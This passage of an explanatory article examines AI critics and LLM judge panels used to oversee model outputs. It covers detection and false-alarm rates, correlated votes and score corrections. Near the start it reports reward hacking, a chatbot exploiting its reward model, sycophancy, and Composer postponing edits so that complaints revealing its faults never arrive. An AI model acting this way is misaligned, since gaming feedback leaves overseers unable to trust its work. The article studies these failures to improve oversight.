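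Meta's experience partly supports Cursor. For the twelfth version of its social chatbot, the reward model rated the new answers better than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the A/B test with real users, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Because the test measured engagement rather than the reward model's score, it revealed that the policy had exploited errors in the reward model. OpenAI's A/B tests, which included the same kind of thumbs ratings that it had added to training, didn't reveal the sycophancy.

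Composer's postponed edits are a harder case for Cursor's argument. The team found them by monitoring how often the model edited code, not from the feedback it was training on. A policy that avoids complaints prevents the reports that would expose it, so a developer also has to track how much work the model does.

Faults that users don't notice are even harder to detect through feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, one group of about 50 cases involved users who had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs with Claude's support and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another group of about 50, users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, and they often came back to say they had immediately regretted it. Live feedback can reveal the harm in the second group,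 because those users recognised it and returned to the same conversation, but not the harm in the first group while those users still believe what they were told.

A programmer will probably object at once if an edit stops the program from running. But if an edit contains a security flaw that nobody notices for months, the edit stays in the code and Cursor's measure counts it as a success. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. That should expose more of the faults that appear on first use, but not those that take months to cause trouble.

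## AI critics that report only faults

Users miss many faults, so developers also use AI critics to look for them. A critic can examine every output, including those that users never rate. But it may miss faults or report ones that don't exist, so developers can't be sure from its report alone whether an output is sound.

How informative a critic's objection or silence is depends on the share of outputs that are faulty, the share of faulty outputs the critic objects to (its detection rate), and the share of sound outputs it objects to (its false-alarm rate).

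### What an objection and an empty list are worth

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are faulty, and a critic objects to 60% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it objects to 60 faulty ones and 180 sound ones, so 25% of its objections are right. It returns an empty list for the other 40 faulty outputs and 720 sound ones, so 5.3% of those are faulty.

The critic provides some information, because an objection raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 25% and silence lowers it to 5.3%. But discarding every output with an objection removes three sound outputs for each faulty one, and treating an empty list as approval lets through 40 of the 100 faulty outputs.

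In terms of odds, an objection multiplies the odds of a fault by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 3 here. Silence multiplies them by:

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.4/0.8 = 1/2

A critic that objected to a random 60% of all outputs would catch just as many faults, but both ratios would be 1, so the developer would learn nothing from its objections or its silence. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

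A critic is also more likely to raise a false alarm when the output is longer. If it checks a sound proof in ten steps, with an independent 2% chance of inventing a fault at each step, it will object to about 18% of such proofs.

### Caught bugs and invented bugs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. Saunders's team also found signs that models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. A critic may therefore report no faults even when the underlying model could have recognised one.

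*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code and introduced in 2024. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers tested whether critics could find them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented more.

The researchers could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. They had CriticGPT write several critiques and picked the one with the highest score, which combined a reward model's score with a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

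The wording of a request can also make a critic harsher. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs and asked whether each met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also told the model to explain the problem and fix the code if its answer was no.

The longer prompt led models to reject more correct programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were:

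| Share of "correct" programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, after testing the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after also checking disputed programs by hand or with new inputs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models were much less harsh, but the longer prompt still increased rejections by roughly half. When the same model judged the same program under both prompts, 158 of 2,537 pairs of verdicts changed from acceptance to rejection under the longer prompt, and 22 changed the other way. The longer prompt requires no extra work after an acceptance, so its request for a fix may increase rejections by suggesting that there is something to fix. Neither study isolates that effect.

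The explanations and fixes were often useful when the code was faulty. Farrag found that 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests. But when models rejected programs with no known defect, 29% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A developer who applies a critic's fixes automatically will therefore break some working code.

### Reasons before verdicts

Whether a critic gives its verdict before or after its reasons also matters. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review computer chip designs written in Verilog. By default, the models gave the verdict first. In 15 cases, a model then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For example, one model approved a circuit and then explained that the circuit computed the wrong function.

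Mahmud tested two changes separately on three of the weaker models: putting the reason before the verdict, and telling the model to trace the circuit's logic step by step. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict tripled the length of the answers but lowered accuracy by about a point. Asking for the trace before the verdict raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected fewer sound designs.

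Some models rejected sound designs because they misapplied Verilog's rules, and others because they invented requirements about timing or coding style. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found similar mistakes in reviews of ordinary software. It attributes 19% of the wrong rejections to models misunderstanding the code, and lists complaints about qualities other than correctness among the less common causes.

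Training can reward a critic that invents faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier, a model trained to score mathematical proofs as human experts would. The verifier could earn the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the faults it listed didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and used its feedback to train the verifier.

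### Requiring an explicit "all correct"

A developer can require a critic to approve sound work explicitly. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small critic that reads a mathematical solution step by step and must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. This prevents a missing answer from being mistaken for approval, which can happen when a critic signals approval with an empty list of faults.

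Training also rewards the critic for recognising sound work. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, so the critic gets as much for returning −1 on a sound solution as for finding the first mistake in a faulty one.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepCritic and other models on solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the harder Omni-MATH. All of them had to give the same kind of explicit answer:

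| Critic | First wrong step found (MATH) | False alarms (MATH) | First wrong step found (Omni-MATH) | False alarms (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 84% | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 13% | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, the model DeepCritic started from | 23% | 14% | 15% | 19% |
| DeepCritic | 64% | 16% | 48% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 6% | 39% | 16% |

The first Llama result shows that giving a critic a way to approve isn't enough, because Llama could approve a solution by returning −1 but still rejected 84% of the sound MATH solutions. Qwen2.5-Math had the opposite problem and rarely objected to anything. The two models had similar scores, 19 and 22 out of 100, on F1, a standard measure that combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. A developer who looked only at F1 therefore couldn't tell whether a critic objected too often or too rarely.

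Training helped DeepCritic find far more mistakes, but it also made it raise more false alarms on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the share of faulty solutions in which it found the first wrong step rose from 29% to 61%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 6%.

These figures for finding mistakes are lower than detection rates would be, because a critic gets no credit for objecting to a faulty solution if it names the wrong step. They are still appropriate when another model will use the critique to fix the solution. In one test, Qwen2.5 7B solved 74% of 500 MATH problems and then revised the solutions that a critic had rejected. When the untrained Qwen model was the critic, the revisions fixed 0.8% of the solutions but spoiled 2.6%, so accuracy fell to 72.2%. With DeepCritic, the revisions fixed 4.6% and spoiled 1.4%, raising accuracy to 77.2%.

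Some systems define what an empty list of faults means. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models that write and check proofs, an empty list of errors counts as a verdict that the proof is correct. The same rule provides rewards for training a verifier.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

How well a critic does depends heavily on what it is checking. Recchia and colleagues tested five models on sound and flawed answers in several subjects. The table below combines some of their results with those of Mahmud and Farrag. The last two columns apply each critic's rates to a set of outputs in which 10% are faulty:

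| Critic and material | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Objections that are right | Silent outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, chip designs | 96.5% | 1.8% | 86% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, chip designs | 98.2% | 58.8% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chip designs | 73.7% | 41.2% | 17% | 4.7% |
| Farrag's six models, short programs | 99.2% | 5.9% | 65% | 0.1% |
| o3-mini, Python programs | 97.8% | 3.5% | 76% | 0.3% |
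| o3-mini, science answers | 95.8% | 44.5% | 19% | 0.8% |
| o3-mini, medical answers | 78.1% | 0% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medical answers | 23.8% | 0% | 100% | 7.8% |

Here, "silent" includes an explicit verdict of "correct", because all these critics had to give a verdict. A critic that could only list faults might have different rates.

GPT-4.1's objections to chip designs are nearly useless, but its approval is about as trustworthy as Claude Haiku 5.5's. It approves only about 37% of the designs, though, so an engineer would have to check the rest some other way. Llama's approval of a medical answer is much weaker evidence. It lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7.8%, because Llama misses three quarters of the faulty answers.

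Most of the critics in Mahmud's study were harsh rather than lenient. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, while the share of sound designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The critics rejected sound designs 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Half the designs in the test were faulty. If only 10% were faulty, false alarms would outnumber missed faults by about 50 to 1 at the same error rates.

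The same model can reject sound answers often in one subject and rarely in another. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 45% of the sound science answers but none of the 62 sound medical ones. With so few medical answers, its false-alarm rate in medicine could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, if 10% of answers were faulty, about a third of its objections would be wrong.

The medical answers also came from GPT-4. The sound ones were its correct answers in a set of questions chosen mainly because GPT-4 got them wrong, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise as sound. But the flawed medical answers contained mistakes that GPT-4 had made naturally, whereas the flawed science answers contained mistakes that a model and human experts had inserted on purpose. Natural mistakes may be harder to catch. When Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 chip designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural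 bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

People can find these checks difficult too. In the medical test, individual clinicians detected 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly flagged 8% of the sound ones. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

Detection rates can also overstate a critic's ability because they count objections made for the wrong reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, objected to 96% of the flawed science answers but named the same first error as the experts in only 53%. Some of these mismatches may reflect ambiguity about where an argument first goes wrong. Even when Recchia and colleagues showed a model the sound and flawed versions together, it agreed with the experts on the first error only 74% of the time.

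In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess critiques from an older benchmark that had graded critics only on their verdicts. In 26% of cases the verdict was right but the critique was poor, and in another 15% the critique was good but the verdict was wrong.

Research-level proofs are harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three standard procedures on 10 invalid and 11 valid proofs. All three repeatedly approved some invalid proofs and rejected some valid ones, often over conventions that mathematicians leave unstated. A stricter procedure, which had to confirm each flaw before reporting it, found the fatal mistake in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the valid ones. For the other three, it returned either "flawed" or "open", meaning unsettled. A critic that can only approve or object has to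 report an unsettled case as one or the other.

### False alarms that turn out to be right

A critic's false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the labels used to measure it. Farrag found that the test code for one of Jin and Chen's three sets of programs defined the checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed.

Even after Farrag replaced those tests and removed the programs that failed, 79 of the 424 programs still labelled correct had defects. Many failed only on extreme inputs, such as very large numbers. One group of 39 newly discovered defects included 29 that a model had already named when rejecting the program. Correcting the labels cut the false-alarm rate for the longer prompt from 16.0% to 5.9%.

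But this correction is itself one-sided, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that at least one model had rejected. A defective program that every model accepted could easily have stayed in the "correct" group, so the true miss rate may be higher than the 1% Farrag measured.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports the same pattern with proofs. When GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected olympiad proofs labelled correct, most of their objections identified serious errors that the human graders had overlooked, but many smaller models made large numbers of unfounded objections. As critics improve, developers will have to check more disputed cases by hand to find out whether the critic or the label is wrong.

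For code, some of that checking can be automated. Jin and Chen proposed running the critic's fix alongside the original program. If the two behave identically, or the fix fails where the original works, their filter rejects the objection. In Farrag's replication, the filter rejected 62 of 195 objections to Python programs labelled correct, but also 11 correct objections to buggy ones.

### ProofCouncil: a critic that has seen earlier drafts

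ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) is an AI system for unsolved mathematical problems. An author model writes and revises a proof, and a critic model reviews each draft. GPT-5.5 Pro was used for both roles. The critic must list its concerns and state whether the answer is ready. It normally remembers its earlier reviews, but the system replaces it with a fresh critic every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier drafts accepts a proof, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system returns it as a solution.

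The researchers entered ProofCouncil in FirstProof, a challenge in which expert referees graded solutions to ten research problems. On the tenth problem, the critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted seven versions, and fresh critics rejected all seven. The referees agreed with the fresh critics that the solution was incomplete.

A critic may become more lenient because the author has responded to its complaints, even if the proof still has other gaps. However, the fresh critics saw only drafts that another critic had accepted, and the comparison comes from a single problem. The comparison doesn't show how often fresh critics would reject a good proof that an experienced critic would accept.

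ProofCouncil's critics had to give a verdict, which made their position clear, but on other problems the verdict was wrong. On the eighth problem, a critic accepted a wrong proof that relied on a technical claim its references didn't support. On the third, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues investigated the wrong acceptance by showing GPT-5.5 Pro the submission again. It partly identified the weak point but called for only minor revisions. After being shown a human solution, it acknowledged that the missing part was substantial. The critic may therefore have noticed the gap but underestimated how serious it was. A critic told to report only serious faults could have returned an empty list for this proof.

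Using the same model as author and critic may also make some mistakes harder to catch. In an earlier test on problems from working mathematicians, two of ProofCouncil's answers solved an easier problem than the mathematician had meant. Schmitt and colleagues note that the critic interprets the question the same way as the author, so it is unlikely to catch this mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns of the same danger when the model that proposes a result and the model that checks it both treat a false lemma as true. A fresh critic wouldn't necessarily help, since it could make the same mistake.

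### How people read a missing warning

Whether a critic's silence does harm depends partly on how people interpret it. Economists have a theory about silence from someone who could reveal what they know. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale of 1 to 5, can prove it but can't lie, and wants buyers to think it is as high as possible. A seller with a 5 will reveal it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 will reveal that too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so buyers end up assuming that silence means a 1.

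Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested this theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One participant saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it. Another then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first participant earned more for a high one. People generally revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, including some above the very lowest. When the number was withheld, guessers guessed too high on average. They became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round.

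The theory applies when the silent party has a reason to hide a result, as a seller does. In the antidepressant trials, for example, 22 of the 23 unpublished results were negative or questionable. An AI critic that reports no faults usually isn't hiding any, so its silence should count as evidence against a fault. Readers may still be more reassured than the critic's detection rate justifies.

Warnings on news stories can cause this mistake. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people true and false headlines and asked whether they would share them. Without labels, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines as false, that figure fell to 16.1% for the marked ones but rose to 36.2% for the unmarked false ones. Some readers apparently took a missing label to mean that fact-checkers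 had found nothing wrong.

That inference is reasonable if fact-checkers have examined every headline, but not if most are still unchecked. In another version of the experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as true. People were willing to share only 26.9% of the unmarked false headlines, so the extra confidence disappeared. When both labels are in use, a missing label more plausibly means that nobody has checked the story.

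Missing warnings can also mislead experts. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty specialists read 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others read the same cases without them. When the software failed to mark a cancer at all, specialists who used it detected the cancer about 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't.

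A programmer who reads an AI critic's report before checking the code is in a similar position. Both see marks only where the software suspects a problem, and may look less carefully at the unmarked parts. The effect may differ in size in other settings, because the cases included many more software failures than a clinic would normally see and the two groups were different people. But the result shows why a critic's detection rate can't simply be added to a person's, since the person may search less carefully with the critic's help.

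In some newer systems, the critic selects what people review. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one AI model labels images or text, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people correct the labels with the highest estimates. On most of the datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained on fully human labels, while the method saved up to 90% of the human work.

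With a fixed cut-off, however, people never see a wrong label that the critic rates as safe. Lin and colleagues also describe a rule that selects labels for review at random, in proportion to their estimated chance of being wrong. People then review some of the labels that the critic rated as probably right, and can find some of the mistakes it missed.

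## Combining the votes of several critics or judges

A developer who doesn't trust one critic can ask several and reject an output once a set number of them object. Suppose five critics each object to 60% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, like the single critic in the earlier example, and make their mistakes independently. If one objection is enough to reject an output, an output is accepted only when none of the five objects. That happens for 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or 1%, of faulty outputs, but also for only 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%, of sound ones.

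For any other rule, the chance that at least k of n critics object is:

sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × x<sup>j</sup> × (1 − x)<sup>n − j</sup>

Here x is the detection rate if the output is faulty and the false-alarm rate if it is sound, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j critics out of n. If 10% of outputs are faulty, the rules compare like this:

| Objections needed to reject | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Rejections that are right | Accepted outputs that are faulty |
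|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic working alone | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 67% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 26% | 28% | 1.3% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 68% | 6% | 57% | 3.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 0.7% | 85% | 6.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 0.03% | 96% | 9.3% |

The majority rule is better than a single critic in every column. Whether it is the best rule depends on how much worse it is to let a fault through than to reject a sound output. If it is five times as bad, the majority rule does best. Above eight times, it is better to reject on two objections, and above 48 times, on one.

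Silence from all five critics is strong evidence against a fault here. Each silent critic halves the odds of a fault, so five divide the odds by 32, and the chance of a fault falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 290.

### When critics make the same mistakes

These results depend on the critics being independent. If the five were identical, every rule would reject 60% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, and four of the critics would be redundant. Real panels fall between these two cases because some faults are hard for every model to detect.

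The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between by letting the chance of an objection vary from one output to the next while keeping the same average. If the correlation between critics is 0.4, the first critic still misses 40% of faults. But the faults it misses are probably harder to spot, so the second critic misses 64% of them. The third misses 74% of the faults that got past the first two, the fourth 80% of those that remain, and the fifth 84%. The chance that all five miss a fault is the product of these rates, 13%, compared with 1% for independent critics.

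| | Independent | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection: faulty and sound outputs rejected | 99% and 67% | 87% and 43% | 60% and 20% |
| Majority: faulty and sound outputs rejected | 68% and 6% | 62% and 17% | 60% and 20% |
| Chance of a fault when all five are silent | 0.3% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

At a correlation of 0.4, a majority vote of five critics is barely better than one critic. If none of the five objects, the odds of a fault fall by a factor of about 4.5, roughly the same as when two independent critics don't object. One benefit of correlation is that false alarms tend to fall on the same outputs, so rejecting on any objection discards less sound work.

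Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the formula on juries made by asking one model the same question several times. It predicted the accuracy of a majority vote with a typical error of less than one percentage point on two datasets, while a calculation that assumed independence was off by 8 to 9 points. The correlations were high, between 0.66 and 0.97 on one of the datasets, which makes asking the same model again a poor way to build a panel. On that dataset, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

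### How many votes a panel is worth

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the panel's:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

Five critics with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.9 votes. However many more the developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5.

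In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and five of them would have provided 90% of that. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

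Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Panels of ten independently drawn human labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same measure, so ambiguous sentences account for part of the loss. They don't account for all of it, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

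Other panels give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kinds of question. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes automated labelling for online shops, combined 21 configurations of models and prompts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better, and compared small open-weight models with leading commercial ones:

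| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues: large mixed panel | 32 | – | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

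The three leading models were right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Coming from different companies made little difference. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, models from the same family were more strongly correlated (0.53) than models from different families (0.34).

Counting correlated votes as independent can also make one AI system look reliably better than another when the evidence is weak. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs of answers, each with ten votes from the five open-weight models. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it treated each pair as one observation.

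### Panels against their best member

If nine judges are worth about two votes, a panel may not be worth its extra cost over a single good judge. In Kohli's three main datasets, the panel's majority beat the best single judge by 0.2 points in one and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points in the others. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-judge juries that could be formed from its five best small models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges' grades didn't clearly beat the most accurate judge on any of seven datasets. The 21-member panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its members.

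These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because nobody can tell which judge is best without labelled data. A panel at least protects a developer from accidentally relying on the worst judge. More sophisticated ways of counting votes don't add much accuracy. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and one made up of equally accurate judges whose errors are independent.

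Changing the members seems more promising. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges whose errors were different. The new members ranked 15th or lower out of 32 for accuracy, yet the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the judges they replaced had been accurate but redundant. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence, 3.8 effective votes, from a panel that mixed leading models with small ones. However, on one dataset this panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so independence doesn't always make up for less accurate members.

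Some judges can also make similar errors even when the average correlation across all judges is low. When Hossain and colleagues removed one cluster of judges with similar errors, 104 of 319 wrong majority verdicts became right.

Agreement within a panel doesn't show that its verdicts are accurate either. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft grades office assistants by a majority vote of three models. Regrading the same answers changed the scores very little, and any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the claims they checked. These results show that the grading is repeatable, but judges that consistently make the same mistakes would also pass both checks.

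### Fourteen lenient judges

The harsh critics in Mahmud's study of chip designs raised far more false alarms than they missed faults. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models comment on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled all the comments by six of the models, almost 6,000, and found 92.4% valid.

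Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments, so their false-alarm rates were below 4%. But they typically rejected under 25% of the invalid comments, a share called the true negative rate or detection rate. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a judge that approved everything would be right 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid comments.

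Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. They scored each method by its largest error across the six models with human labels:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority: accept if at least 8 of 14 approve | 14.8 points |
| Majority, after repairing missing votes | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto: reject if at least 4 of 14 object, after the same repair | 2.8 points |

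The worst single judge was too harsh. It accepted only 75.2% of the comments by Qwen Coder Plus, although 92.8% of all that model's comments were valid.

A veto by four judges suits a panel that rarely objects. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority rule, and rejected 4.5% of valid ones. It is still a poor filter. Out of 1,000 comments, 76 would be invalid, and the veto would catch only 23 of them while rejecting 42 valid ones. The share of invalid comments would fall from 7.6% before the veto to 5.6% among those accepted.

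The veto estimates the overall share of valid comments well because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. It wrongly accepts 53 comments and wrongly rejects 42, so its estimate is only about one point too high. The mistakes nearly cancel only when most comments are valid. If the same panel, with the same error rates, judged a model whose comments were valid half the time, its estimate under the veto would be 82%.

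Lowering the threshold further would catch more invalid comments, but even a rule that rejected on a single objection would miss about 26% of them, because none of the 14 judges objected to those. If the judges had been independent and had each caught 20% of the invalid comments, only about 4% would have drawn no objection.

Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to set the threshold at four objections. They found the best threshold by comparing the results with the experts' verdicts, and a developer with a different panel or task would have to do the same. When they tested the veto on held-out models without repairing the missing votes, its largest error was 4.4 points.

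### What to do with a missing vote

About 9.7% of the judges' votes were missing. Judges had to repeat each comment and its line number along with their verdict, and the software discarded the vote if the repeated text or number didn't match the original. Some judges also invented labels such as "partially valid". The researchers recovered many of these votes by accepting close matches and standardising the labels, which left 3.5% missing.

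The majority rule needs eight approvals to accept a comment, so a missing vote has the same effect as an objection. Suppose seven judges approve a comment, one objects and six votes are missing. The majority rule rejects the comment, even though only one judge objected. The veto rejects a comment only if at least four judges object, so it in effect counts the missing votes as approvals and accepts this one.

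When all 14 votes are present, a veto by four is the same as requiring 11 approvals. The two rules differ only when votes are missing. Jain and colleagues tried requiring ten approvals, which did slightly worse than the veto because of missing votes.

The missing votes probably clustered on certain comments. If each vote had a separate 9.7% chance of being lost, and judges independently approved 96% of valid comments, a valid comment would fall short of eight approvals about once in a thousand. That is far too rare to explain why repairing the votes cut the largest error by ten points. Votes would cluster if, for instance, many judges misquoted the same long comment.

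Approval is the safer default when most comments are valid. If every vote on a comment were missing, accepting it would be wrong 7.6% of the time, and rejecting it 92.4% of the time. If most comments were invalid, rejecting would be the better guess.

Rejection can be the better default for missing votes even when most outputs are valid. A missing vote might be a sign of trouble, for example if judges tend to crash on badly garbled outputs. With 92.4% of comments valid, votes would have to go missing about 12 times as often on invalid comments as on valid ones before rejection became the better default. Likewise, if accepting an invalid output does more than 12 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one, a safety check should treat a missing verdict as an objection, whereas a veto would approve everything if all the judges crashed.

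### Correcting a score for known errors

A developer who only wants to know what share of outputs is acceptable doesn't need a reliable verdict on each one. If d is a judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the judge accepts this share of outputs:

share accepted = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)

The first part is the sound outputs it rightly accepts, and the second is the faulty ones it misses. Solving for q, the true approval rate, gives:

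q = (share accepted − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

The critic with rates of 60% and 20% accepts 76% of outputs when 90% are sound. Putting 76% into the second formula gives (0.76 − 0.40) / 0.40, or 90%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

However, people have to label some outputs to measure d and f, and the formula divides any error by d − f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 random outputs, of which 180 are sound and 20 faulty, and the critic checks a very large number of others. By the paper's formula, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the developer ignored the critic and reported only that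 180 of the 200 were sound, the margin would be about 4 points.

With a better judge, such as one with the rates that Claude Haiku 5.5 achieved on chip designs (96.5% and 1.8%), the same 200 labels would give a margin of about 2 points. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still removed most of the bias for all six models they examined. It can also reduce the number of new labels needed later, since d and f can be reused as long as they don't change.

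Jain and colleagues extended this idea to all 14 judges and all 14 comment-writing models at once. In the notation used here, their equation for judge j and model i is:

share accepted = q<sub>i</sub>(1 − f<sub>j</sub>) + (1 − q<sub>i</sub>)(1 − d<sub>j</sub>)

Each of the 196 combinations of judge and model gives one observed share. A computer uses these shares to estimate 42 unknowns: one q for each model and two error rates for each judge. It searches for values that reproduce the observed shares while staying close to the human labels where these exist.

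Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. More judges can't fix this, because different answers fit the data equally well. If every judge accepts 90% of one model's comments and 80% of another's, those may be the true rates of valid comments. But the true rates would be 80% and 60% if the judges accept every valid comment and half of the invalid ones.

Labelling one model's comments reduced the error to about that of the best veto, and labelling five models' comments reduced it to 1.2 points. The 1.2 points is an average over tests that each held out one model, while the veto's 2.8 points is its largest error across six models, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But with at least four models labelled, even the least helpful choice of labels gave a smaller error than the best voting rule.

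### When the error rates change

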